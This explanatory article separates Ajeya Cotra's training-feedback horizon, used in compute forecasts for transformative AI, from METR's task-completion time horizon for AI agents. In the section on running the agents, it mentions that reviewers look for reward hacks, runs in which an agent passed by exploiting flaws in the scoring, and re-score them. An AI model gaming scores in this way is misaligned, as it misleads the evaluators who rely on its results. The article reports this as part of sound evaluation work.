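# Training-feedback horizon and task-completion time horizon: two measures of AI that are often confused

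## Background: two quantities called a horizon

People who forecast artificial intelligence use the word "horizon" for two different quantities, both stated in units of time. The training-feedback horizon is the amount of experience a model needs during training to learn one useful lesson. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced it in 2020 under the name "effective horizon length". The task-completion time horizon measures how large a job a finished AI agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published measurements of it since March 2025, and a news story that mentions an AI's "time horizon" is almost certainly referring to METR's number.

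In poker, a lesson can take a long time to learn even though feedback is quick. A hand is over in a couple of minutes, but luck decides so many hands that a player who changes her style may need to play thousands to find out whether the change helped. The training-feedback horizon of learning poker is therefore long. This horizon doesn't measure how tough a tournament she can win once she has learned the game.

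People misunderstand METR's time horizon even when they aren't confusing it with another kind of horizon. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review remarked in its coverage that people had often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex. The first frequently asked question on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is whether "time horizon" means the length of time an agent can act on its own, which it does not.

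### Training a model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very long series of calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) compared parameters with synapses, the connections between brain cells. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Training means adjusting the parameters until the output improves.

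A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure the computation, or "compute", used in a training run by counting its total FLOP. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI in its 2022 guide to Cotra's report.

Each adjustment relies on training signals, which are pieces of evidence about which way to adjust, such as prediction errors or rewards. Signals differ enormously in how often they arrive and how much information each one provides.

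Feedback is easiest to get in pre-training, the first stage of training a language model. The model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text already contains the actual next token, so every prediction gives the model an error to learn from.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a person or program scores what it did, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One complete attempt at a task is called an episode. An outcome reward scores only the final result, so a model may write and revise code through hundreds of steps and receive a single pass or fail. Such rewards suit work that a computer can check, which is why reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a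 new research direction.

Cotra's report illustrates the stages in order with a company that wants to automate its customer-service calls. The company first pre-trains a model on a large body of internet text, until the model writes grammatical and superficially sensible English. Then it fine-tunes the model, which means continuing the training on narrower material. Here the material is transcripts of real calls, and the model has to predict the representative's replies. Once the model is handling live calls, the company keeps improving it by reinforcement learning. Customers or supervisors rate the calls, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and the main model trains to score well on the predictions. Cotra wrote this in July 2020, and chatbot makers later used much the same recipe.

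Clock time is a poor measure of a model's experience, because a computer can read far faster than a person. Cotra instead used the subjective second, the amount of model processing that corresponds to one second of human experience. A person reads about three or four words of non-technical text per second, so for a language model three or four words make one subjective second, however fast the hardware processes them. A model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time therefore goes through about a thousand subjective seconds.

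### From model to agent

A trained language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is software that lets the model do tasks by giving it tools, such as a command line, and running it in a loop. Each time the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and feeds back the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which sets out METR's metric, uses "agent" to mean the model and the scaffold together.

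A measured time horizon describes a model and its scaffold together. Before a full evaluation, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold, and fixes the causes of spurious failures. The scaffold can be a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works, so its training is over before the test begins.

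METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but their speed does not change the measurement. If a task takes such a person two hours, it counts as a two-hour task even if an agent finishes it in twenty minutes.

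### Cotra and compute anchoring

Cotra wanted to know when AI might become "transformative", meaning it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, compute anchoring, estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model and in what year somebody could afford it. Nobody had trained one, so she based the compute estimate on biology. Her reference points included the processing power of the brain, the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, and the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. To estimate the year, she projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and willingness to spend. Her median estimate for transformative AI was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts a later check against data from 2020 to 2025, which found that she had underestimated the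 annual growth of effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips.

The training-feedback horizon is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse. A large model needs many such rounds of feedback, so in this calculation the total computation needed for training depends on the length of the horizon. Cotra thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Three of her anchors share the same assumptions about the brain and differ in whether they take the horizon to be short, medium or long.

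Cotra (2020) released this work as a draft of more than 200 pages, announcing it on the forum LessWrong on September 18 in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra warned that the draft might well contain errors and asked readers not to share its key charts on social media. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, knows of no earlier discussion of horizons in the literature.

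### Ngo's time-rated AGI and METR's metric

The task-completion time horizon has a different precursor, a short 2023 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo called *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Ngo preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, whereas debate about AGI tends to assume a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. He called a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who are given a fixed time *t* for each task.

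On this scale, a one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognizing objects in pictures and spotting ungrammatical sentences. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exam papers, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would also have to beat them at tasks such as founding a startup, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

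The time limit in this comparison applies only to the human. Ngo didn't limit the AI's computation, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all could nearly always do it with a tiny share of the world's computing power. The definition also doesn't mention how the system was trained. Ngo discussed training only when explaining why he expected longer tasks to be harder. He argued that staying coherent over time is difficult even for people, and that a long attempt takes a language model further from its training data. He also thought that training a network on long tasks takes much more compute, citing Cotra's report. This linked the two horizons early on, with the training-feedback horizon as a possible cause of limits on the task-completion horizon.

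Ngo proposed a scale but no test for it, and nobody could easily test an AI on "most cognitive tasks". In March 2025, METR's announcement *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed a test that times people on a fixed collection of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and reports the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%, or some other stated figure.

Task length is an odd measure of ability by human standards. As the AI Futures Project observes in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a good coder can write both short and long programs, and a poor coder can't write either. METR used length because AI agents often seem to have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together.

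The metric is narrower than Ngo's idea. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on software and research tasks, whereas Ngo had asked about most cognitive work. An agent passes a task by reaching a set standard and does not have to beat most experts. The researchers used one month as the landmark when projecting their trend forward, partly because of what Ngo had written about one-month AGI, but noted in a footnote that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks differs from a one-month AGI.

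### How the two lineages blurred

METR's writers slightly mixed up the origins of the two quantities. In the announcement's first footnote, METR describes its measure as similar to Ngo's t-AGI and cites Cotra's report as an example of other prior work that explored it. In the paper's main text, Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing to describe AI capabilities by human time, and cite Cotra for "similar concepts". Their appendix keeps the two apart: Cotra related training compute to an effective horizon length, and Ngo compared AI systems with human experts. Even there, they make a small shift in wording, which is easy to do when both quantities have the same name. They refer to the effective horizon length of "tasks", but Cotra meant the problem of training a model.

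The AI Futures Project came closer to merging the two quantities. Its post explains METR's graph to general readers and quotes Cotra's definition to account for why AI systems do badly at long tasks that people can manage. A hurried reader could conclude that METR had measured the quantity Cotra defined. The post's first footnote clarifies that Cotra's definition differs somewhat from the group's own, which draws more closely on Ngo's work. The quantity Cotra defined might still explain the one METR measured, but that claim needs its own evidence.

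Cotra has now used both quantities. Kwa and colleagues thank her among the reviewers of their paper, and she has since joined METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses. Those are hours of human work, but a reader who knew only her 2020 report might take them for hours of a model's experience in training.

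| | Training-feedback horizon | Task-completion time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name | Effective horizon length | Time horizon |
| Question | How much data must a model process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse? | How long are the tasks, for a skilled human, that an agent should complete at a stated success rate? |
| Unit | Subjective seconds of model processing | Minutes or hours of human working time |
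| Owner | A training problem | A finished agent, on a particular set of tasks |

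## The training-feedback horizon: definition, formula and evidence

The length of the training-feedback horizon, H, depends partly on how much confidence is required. In Cotra's full wording, which the AI Futures Project quotes, the model must process enough data to tell "with a given level of confidence" whether a small change, or "perturbation", helped or hurt. If two copies of a model differ by one slight adjustment and work through the same material, H is how long they must work before their scores show, with that confidence, which copy is better.

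Training a large model involves computing a gradient, an estimate of how to change all the parameters at once to improve the score, rather than running such comparisons one at a time. The estimate comes from a limited batch of data, and if the batch contains too little evidence, the gradient points in a partly random direction. When the horizon is long, each usable gradient requires a lot of data.

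### What lengthens the horizon

Pre-training on text has about the shortest horizon of any training problem, because feedback comes with every token. Cotra put H for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about one subjective second. In a twenty-minute strategy game where the only feedback is who won, the model makes thousands of decisions over 1,200 subjective seconds before it gets any signal, and that signal doesn't show which decisions mattered.

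Current reasoning models face the same problem when they train on outcome rewards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* cites DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Marking an answer right or wrong gives the model at most one bit of information, so it learns from less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

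Delayed feedback can make a horizon long, as sparse signals can. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on your hand, where feedback arrives in under a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. On that basis, the horizon of running a company could be up to 100 million times longer.

Luck also makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose a change raises a model's win rate in some game from 50% to 51%. Each version would have to play about 20,000 games before the gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the change raised the win rate to 60%, about 200 games each would be enough.

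Trainers often can't observe what they care about, so they use a proxy, such as a reward model that predicts customers' ratings. Random errors in the proxy average out with enough data, but bias doesn't. If customers give high ratings to flattery, no quantity of predicted ratings will show that a more flattering model solves fewer of their problems. The trainer has to wait for scarcer, more direct evidence.

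Finally, some inputs are rare but very important. If one customer-service call in 10,000 is an emergency and the average call lasts three minutes, a model handles about 500 hours of calls for each emergency. A change that ruins its response to emergencies can look harmless, or even helpful, for most of that time.

Reinforcement learning tends to have longer horizons than next-token prediction for these reasons, though Cotra expected large differences within each kind of training.

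### Why H can be shorter than the task

A long task doesn't necessarily have a long training-feedback horizon. In her customer-service example, Cotra used the length of a call (a few minutes) as a cautious estimate of H, but guessed that the true value was much lower. Much of the training goes into learning to write sensible English, where the horizon is close to a single token. The right reply also usually depends on what the customer has just said, and hardly at all on how the call will end.

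OpenAI's bot for the battle game Dota 2 reached a strong level with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, even though a game takes about 20 minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it beat human players despite its mediocre whole-game strategy.

To show how horizons might combine, Cotra imagined a simulated creature that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 timesteps. Controlling its body is complicated, but the feedback on each movement is immediate. The fact that left is the right direction takes 10,000 steps to discover and almost nothing to store. If the creature needs N samples of the short kind and M of the long kind, then

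H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With 99 short samples for every long one, H is about 101 steps. The long samples make up most of this average even though they are only 1% of the samples, but the average is still only about a hundredth of the longest horizon.

Nobody knows what the mixture would be for a transformative model, and H depends heavily on it. Some researchers told Cotra that nearly all the training would consist of predicting the next thing, and that the model would then need very little further training to adapt to long tasks. Another view is that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to be long experiences, in which case H would be at least 1% or 10% of the length of those experiences.

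Cotra also tried a rule in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills ten times longer, and so on, from one second up to about 32 years. H is 15 subjective minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years when q is 0.2. Cotra at first leaned toward thinking long experiences would dominate, but ended up very uncertain.

### The formula

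Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train a model is a product:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| F | Computation the model performs as it runs | FLOP per subjective second |
| H | Training-feedback horizon | Subjective seconds per sample |
| P | Size of the model | Number of parameters |
| K and α | Constants that relate a model's size to the samples it needs | Estimated from earlier models |
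| K × P^α | Amount of feedback needed in total | Number of samples |

A "sample" here is one horizon's worth of experience, enough for the model to learn one useful thing. Larger models need more samples because they have more parameters to set. Cotra used an α of about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the samples. For a transformative model, her distributions centered on a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴ and an F of 10¹⁶, which is ten times her central estimate of F for the human brain.

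A comment under Epoch's post works through the formula in round numbers, recalled from memory. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. It needs 10⁵ subjective seconds, or about 28 hours, for each signal. It needs 10¹⁴ signals. Multiplying these gives

10¹⁶ × 10⁵ × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁵ FLOP

Now set H to one second and leave everything else alone:

10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP

The model's total experience falls from about 300 billion subjective years to about 3 million, and the compute falls by the same factor of 100,000. At Cotra's 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the first run would cost a billion billion dollars and the second 10 trillion. Neither was affordable, but ordinary progress in hardware and algorithms would make the second run affordable decades sooner. The comparison assumes that a model trained on one-second signals could do the same transformative work, which is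 the point in dispute.

Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed an H of one subjective hour, because people need hours of play to get good at a new game. She also assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700, the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million, and given that cost she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, apparently by mistake, since her total matches 3 billion.)

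### Is H an amount of data or a length of time?

One early reader of the draft objected to the units. The definition is phrased as "how much data", which sounds like a quantity of information, but Cotra gives the answer in subjective seconds, and H in the formula is measured in subjective seconds per sample. The reader also couldn't see how a definition about perturbations led to the quantity in the formula. Epoch AI's guide to the report uses both senses in a single list, where H is an amount of data in one entry and a "data point" lasts multiple years in another.

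The subjective second assumes a fixed reading speed, so any amount of text corresponds to a length of time. H is the length of one sample in subjective seconds, and K × P^α is the number of samples. Multiplying them gives the total length of the training data in subjective seconds. Multiplying that by F, the FLOP per subjective second, gives the total training FLOP.

The definition still has two problems. First, the reading speed is a convention, and the equivalent for a model that proves theorems or controls a factory is much less obvious. Second, the definition doesn't specify a level of confidence. Requiring stronger evidence about each perturbation lengthens every H without making any training run more expensive, so K has to shrink to compensate. The absolute value of H therefore means little by itself. The ratio of H between two training problems is informative, with next-token prediction,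 at roughly one second, as the reference point.

### The three anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the plausible values of H into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. She used a log-uniform distribution within each range, so a value between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100 seconds.

| Anchor | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
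| Short-horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium-horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

All the times in the table are subjective. Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, which must be an error because it fits neither the factor of 1,000 nor the median of one year. She assigned the remaining 35% to her other biological anchors and to the possibility that the job would take more compute than any of them implied. One of those anchors, the genome anchor, also assumes a long horizon (1 to 32 subjective years), but for a model with far fewer parameters.

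The case for a long horizon rests on Cotra's view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 400,000 subjective years of the game, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra therefore expected that a transformative model would require meta-learning, in which training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning.

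Comparing how well two models learn requires watching both of them learn something, and a hard skill takes months. Natural selection shaped animals' ability to learn with the same delay, because generations lasted months or years. Cotra took this as a reason to start from a horizon of months or years.

Cotra gave the medium range more weight because she expected researchers to find ways around the problem. People can reward an action that looks promising now, as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic carry over to longer numbers. When a model acts only at the start, the trainer can let the consequences unfold without running the model further, which saves most of the compute. Cotra thought such methods would take years to build up,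 and that they were more likely to reduce H to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later, Cotra shortened her estimate of H. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she no longer thought that the first transformative model would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can. Automating most AI research and engineering might be enough, because the resulting systems could then develop the rest. Programming has plenty of training data that closely resembles the work itself, so a model could get good at it without being an efficient learner.

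She hadn't seen evidence that meta-learning took less compute than she had thought. Instead, she had decided it could come later, after AI systems trained on short horizons had sped up AI research.

Cotra also now put significant weight on a training run that needs about as much compute as scaling a language model up to the size of a brain, with H near one subjective second, as for a pure language model. Her short-horizon anchor, which had a middle value of 32 seconds, had mostly left out this possibility. Such a run could still include reinforcement learning if that stage needed orders of magnitude less data than pre-training. Partly for these reasons, her median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2040.

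Another 2022 development, the "Chinchilla" study of language models, had the opposite effect, for reasons unrelated to H. It found that training data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1. Cotra had used 0.8, based on older measurements. For a model of fixed size, the higher α generally means more samples.

### Do data needs grow in proportion to H?

H is a multiplier in the formula, so doubling the horizon doubles the data required. This is true by definition if H stands for whatever the data requirement is proportional to. The empirical question is then whether something observable in advance, such as the delay before a reward, predicts H.

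Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained small models from scratch in three settings: video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task with an adjustable horizon.

The toy task uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model sees a digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. The next digit is random and has nothing to do with the last one. Because the feedback has no real delay, the researchers could create the effect of one artificially. They set the learning algorithm to credit each reward to earlier answers as well as the latest, with credit shrinking by a factor γ at every step back. They chose

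γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

where h is the number of steps over which the algorithm pays attention to rewards. At h = 1, γ is zero and each reward counts only for the answer that earned it. At h = 256, the highest value they tried, γ is about 0.992, and a correct "7" brings credit to hundreds of earlier answers that did nothing to cause it.

Misplaced credit makes the gradient noisier, and the researchers worked out by how much. For a simple algorithm, the variance of the gradient is approximately

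Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that belongs to the task whatever the horizon, and Π is the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the bracket is zero and only Σ is left. For large h the bracket is close to h. A batch c times larger exactly cancels a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of samples needed should follow a straight line that doesn't start at zero:

Samples needed = a + b × h

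To check this, Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits it took to train networks of different sizes to label 99% correctly. The counts closely followed the predicted line at longer horizons. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons, and at the shortest horizons the count fell as h rose, which the researchers attributed to imperfect training settings.

The constant a makes a large practical difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1,000 and b is 1. Raising h from 10 to 20 barely changes the number of samples needed, from 1,010 to 1,020, while raising it from 100,000 to 200,000 nearly doubles the number. Cotra's multiplier is right when h is very large and much too pessimistic when h is small. Hilton and colleagues said it was unclear whether h ever gets that large in realistic tasks.

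#### Procgen and Dota 2

The researchers didn't vary h in the video games. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning follows the same kind of regular law as language modeling, but the raw scores made this hard to see. In the shooting game StarPilot, scoring 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but scoring 15 or 20 takes little more skill. They therefore rated each model by the minimum compute any model in the same family would need to reach its score. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size and experience once they excluded an early stretch of training.

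They could then estimate the best model size for a given compute budget C. It grew as a power of C, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the environment. An exponent of 0.5 means data and parameters should grow at the same rate, which corresponds to an α of 1. The measured range corresponds to values of α from about 1.5 down to 0.25. Hilton and colleagues warned against taking these exponents literally, and thought careful measurement might bring all of them close to 0.5.

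The differences in the multiplier were too large to be explained by measurement error. Dota 2 and the digit task with h = 1 had very similar exponents, yet a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use its compute efficiently. This fits Cotra's view that training problems can share a scaling law but differ by a large constant factor. It doesn't show that the horizon causes the difference, because the two tasks differ in nearly every other way too.

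Although the digit task produced a straight line, it is narrow evidence. Because the digits are independent, the model doesn't need to explore, whereas in most environments it first has to stumble on behavior that earns a reward. The experiment also isolates one ingredient of H and leaves out sparse rewards and noise, which Hilton and colleagues said might change the exponents as well as the multiplier. In a real environment, the horizon might grow during training, as the model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

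### Epoch's doubts

Epoch examined what it called the horizon length hypothesis, the idea that a task's horizon length predicts the compute needed to learn it. The hypothesis requires all tasks to share one scaling exponent, with the horizon as a multiplier. If two tasks had exponents of 0.8 and 1, no fixed value of H could describe the gap in their data needs, because the gap would grow with model size, from a factor of about 63 at a billion parameters to about 630 at 100 trillion.

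Epoch's researcher found the hypothesis somewhat plausible on theoretical grounds. The variance of gradient estimates increases with the time horizon, and reducing it takes proportionally more samples. Several results in learning theory also suggest that data should grow in proportion to parameters. But the published measurements disagreed widely. One commenter read the exponents off the post's graph as ranging from about 0.3 to 1.6. The researcher suspected that many of them were wrong, because Chinchilla, the most careful large-scale measurement, found an exponent of 1 after earlier work on language had found a different value. If world-class teams get the exponent wrong, outsiders have little chance of measuring a horizon accurately enough to forecast with it.

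The more damaging objection is that people train models on easy tasks before harder ones, or carry skills over from a different task. A language model does most of its learning in pre-training, at a very short horizon, and then trains less at a longer one. Multiplying the whole run by the longer horizon would vastly overstate the compute required.

Reasoning about the nature of a task has the same weakness. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within hours or days, from meetings and sales calls, and nobody knows how to break the job into its shorter parts and weigh them. The researcher suggested splitting a training run into phases and estimating each with its own horizon, but hadn't tried it. The post concludes that the hypothesis may offer qualitative insight but can't in practice be used to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, though it describes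 this conclusion as weak.

### Experiments on language models since 2025

The models in Hilton and colleagues' experiments were tiny by current standards and had no pre-training. More recent studies train language models on tasks of different lengths. Length is only one factor in H, so these studies test Cotra's assumption indirectly.

*Horizon Generalization* confirms that length by itself can make learning harder. Microsoft Research kept the decision rules and the reasoning identical and varied only the number of steps to the goal. Models that learned well on short versions broke down on long ones. The causes were uncertainty about which steps deserved credit, which Hilton and colleagues had modeled, and the difficulty of exploration, which they had left out. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten. A model that at first succeeds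 only by luck could need exponentially more attempts as the task gets longer, and for such a model, assuming linear growth would be far too optimistic. Shortening the horizon helped, and extra compute was no substitute.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, though not with language models. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Standard methods failed on long, complex tasks even with a billion recorded steps and larger models. Methods that shortened the effective horizon, for example by splitting decisions into a higher and a lower level, scaled much better.

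The penalty for length was milder in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), which trained agents to use simulated websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per attempt. At 20 actions, noisy credit assignment slowed learning, but the agents recovered after several rounds and became more robust. They ended up better than agents with a lower limit on a complicated content-management site, where the task called for exploration, but the limit made little difference on a simpler discussion site.

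Epoch's point about easy-to-hard training has gained some support. *h1* (2025) chained short grade-school math problems into longer ones, rewarded only the final answer, and moved gradually from short chains to long. A model trained mostly on short chains could match one trained on an even mixture of lengths, as long as it trained for longer. Another experiment, in which a small model learned to multiply numbers, gave the same result for most lengths. This only partly helps anyone using Cotra's formula, because the method needs fewer long examples, which are expensive to collect, but more compute, which is what the formula estimates.

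*Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the permitted length of an agent's interactions to the agent's current competence. To support this, it cites Hilton and colleagues as having shown that the horizon changes the scaling law's multiplier but not its exponent. Hilton and colleagues wrote that this is "mostly" the case, and they had observed it only in the digit task.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives that the training tokens a model needs grow as L^1.25, where L is the length of the longest solution the model should be able to find. Solutions ten times longer therefore need about 18 times the data. The derivation assumes that a model recognizes and memorizes a useful fact the first time it appears, but the paper acknowledges that real models need several exposures. L is also the length of a solution, not the wait for a training signal, though the two can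 coincide with an outcome reward.

There may be no general relation between H and the compute that training needs. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested whether scaling laws predicted results beyond the data used to fit them. Predictions based on average scores failed, but those based on a variant of Elo, the chess rating system, worked well. The paper nevertheless argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. If that is correct, some training problems have no stable K and α, so even a perfect measurement of H wouldn't be enough to predict how much compute they need.

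## The task-completion time horizon: how it is measured and what it shows

The task-completion time horizon is easier to measure than H, because METR can measure it by testing a finished agent. H describes how a model learns, so it can't be determined from the finished model. Most disputes about the time horizon concern how METR designed its test.

### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues describe the suite behind METR's first results, which had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST contributed 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, new single-step tasks lasting between one and 30 seconds, so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

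One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to infer the rules from, takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times as fast.

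Every task comes with full instructions, and a program scores the result. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

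### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the first paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives a single slow worker less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, estimated in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, that switching to the ordinary average would change task lengths by about 25%.

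People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates how long a task takes people. For 21 tasks it had no human times, so its researchers estimated the length.

### Running the agents

An agent attempts each task several times, within limits on tokens and time. METR made about eight runs per task for the paper and now makes six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. On RE-Bench, for example, the agent has to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

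Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR re-scores these runs where necessary. It also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. In theory the thousand or so runs take a day, but broken tasks and infrastructure crashes usually stretch an evaluation to at least a week or two.

Some tasks are close variants of one another, and an agent that can do one can often do them all. METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size so that large families of variants don't dominate the result. A family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

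### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's results:

Probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the task's length in human working time, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The other two numbers, *h* and β, are fitted to the agent's results. *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

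With natural logarithms, the equation simplifies to

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Suppose an agent has these invented success rates:

| Human working time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all four points. For the one-hour tasks, for example, it gives 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67%. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, even though the set contains no two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, because 1 / (1 + t/h) equals 0.8 when t/h is 1/4.

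The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so they aren't independent measurements. In the METR note, Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at hard tasks. Suppose the agent in the example improves from 11% to 33% success on the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on the rest. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, so the 50% horizon rises from two hours to about three, but the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to about 23. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for benchmarks large enough to support one.

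A 99% horizon can't be measured yet. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at every length, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's fitted 99% horizon would be zero.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be well above or below even. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

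*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, found the same all-or-nothing pattern across many models. It examined sets of repeated runs by one model on one task. If the outcome of each run depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of these sets should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Length leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular model, and someone who gives an agent a two-hour task usually doesn't know in advance whether it is one the agent tends to pass or one it tends to fail.

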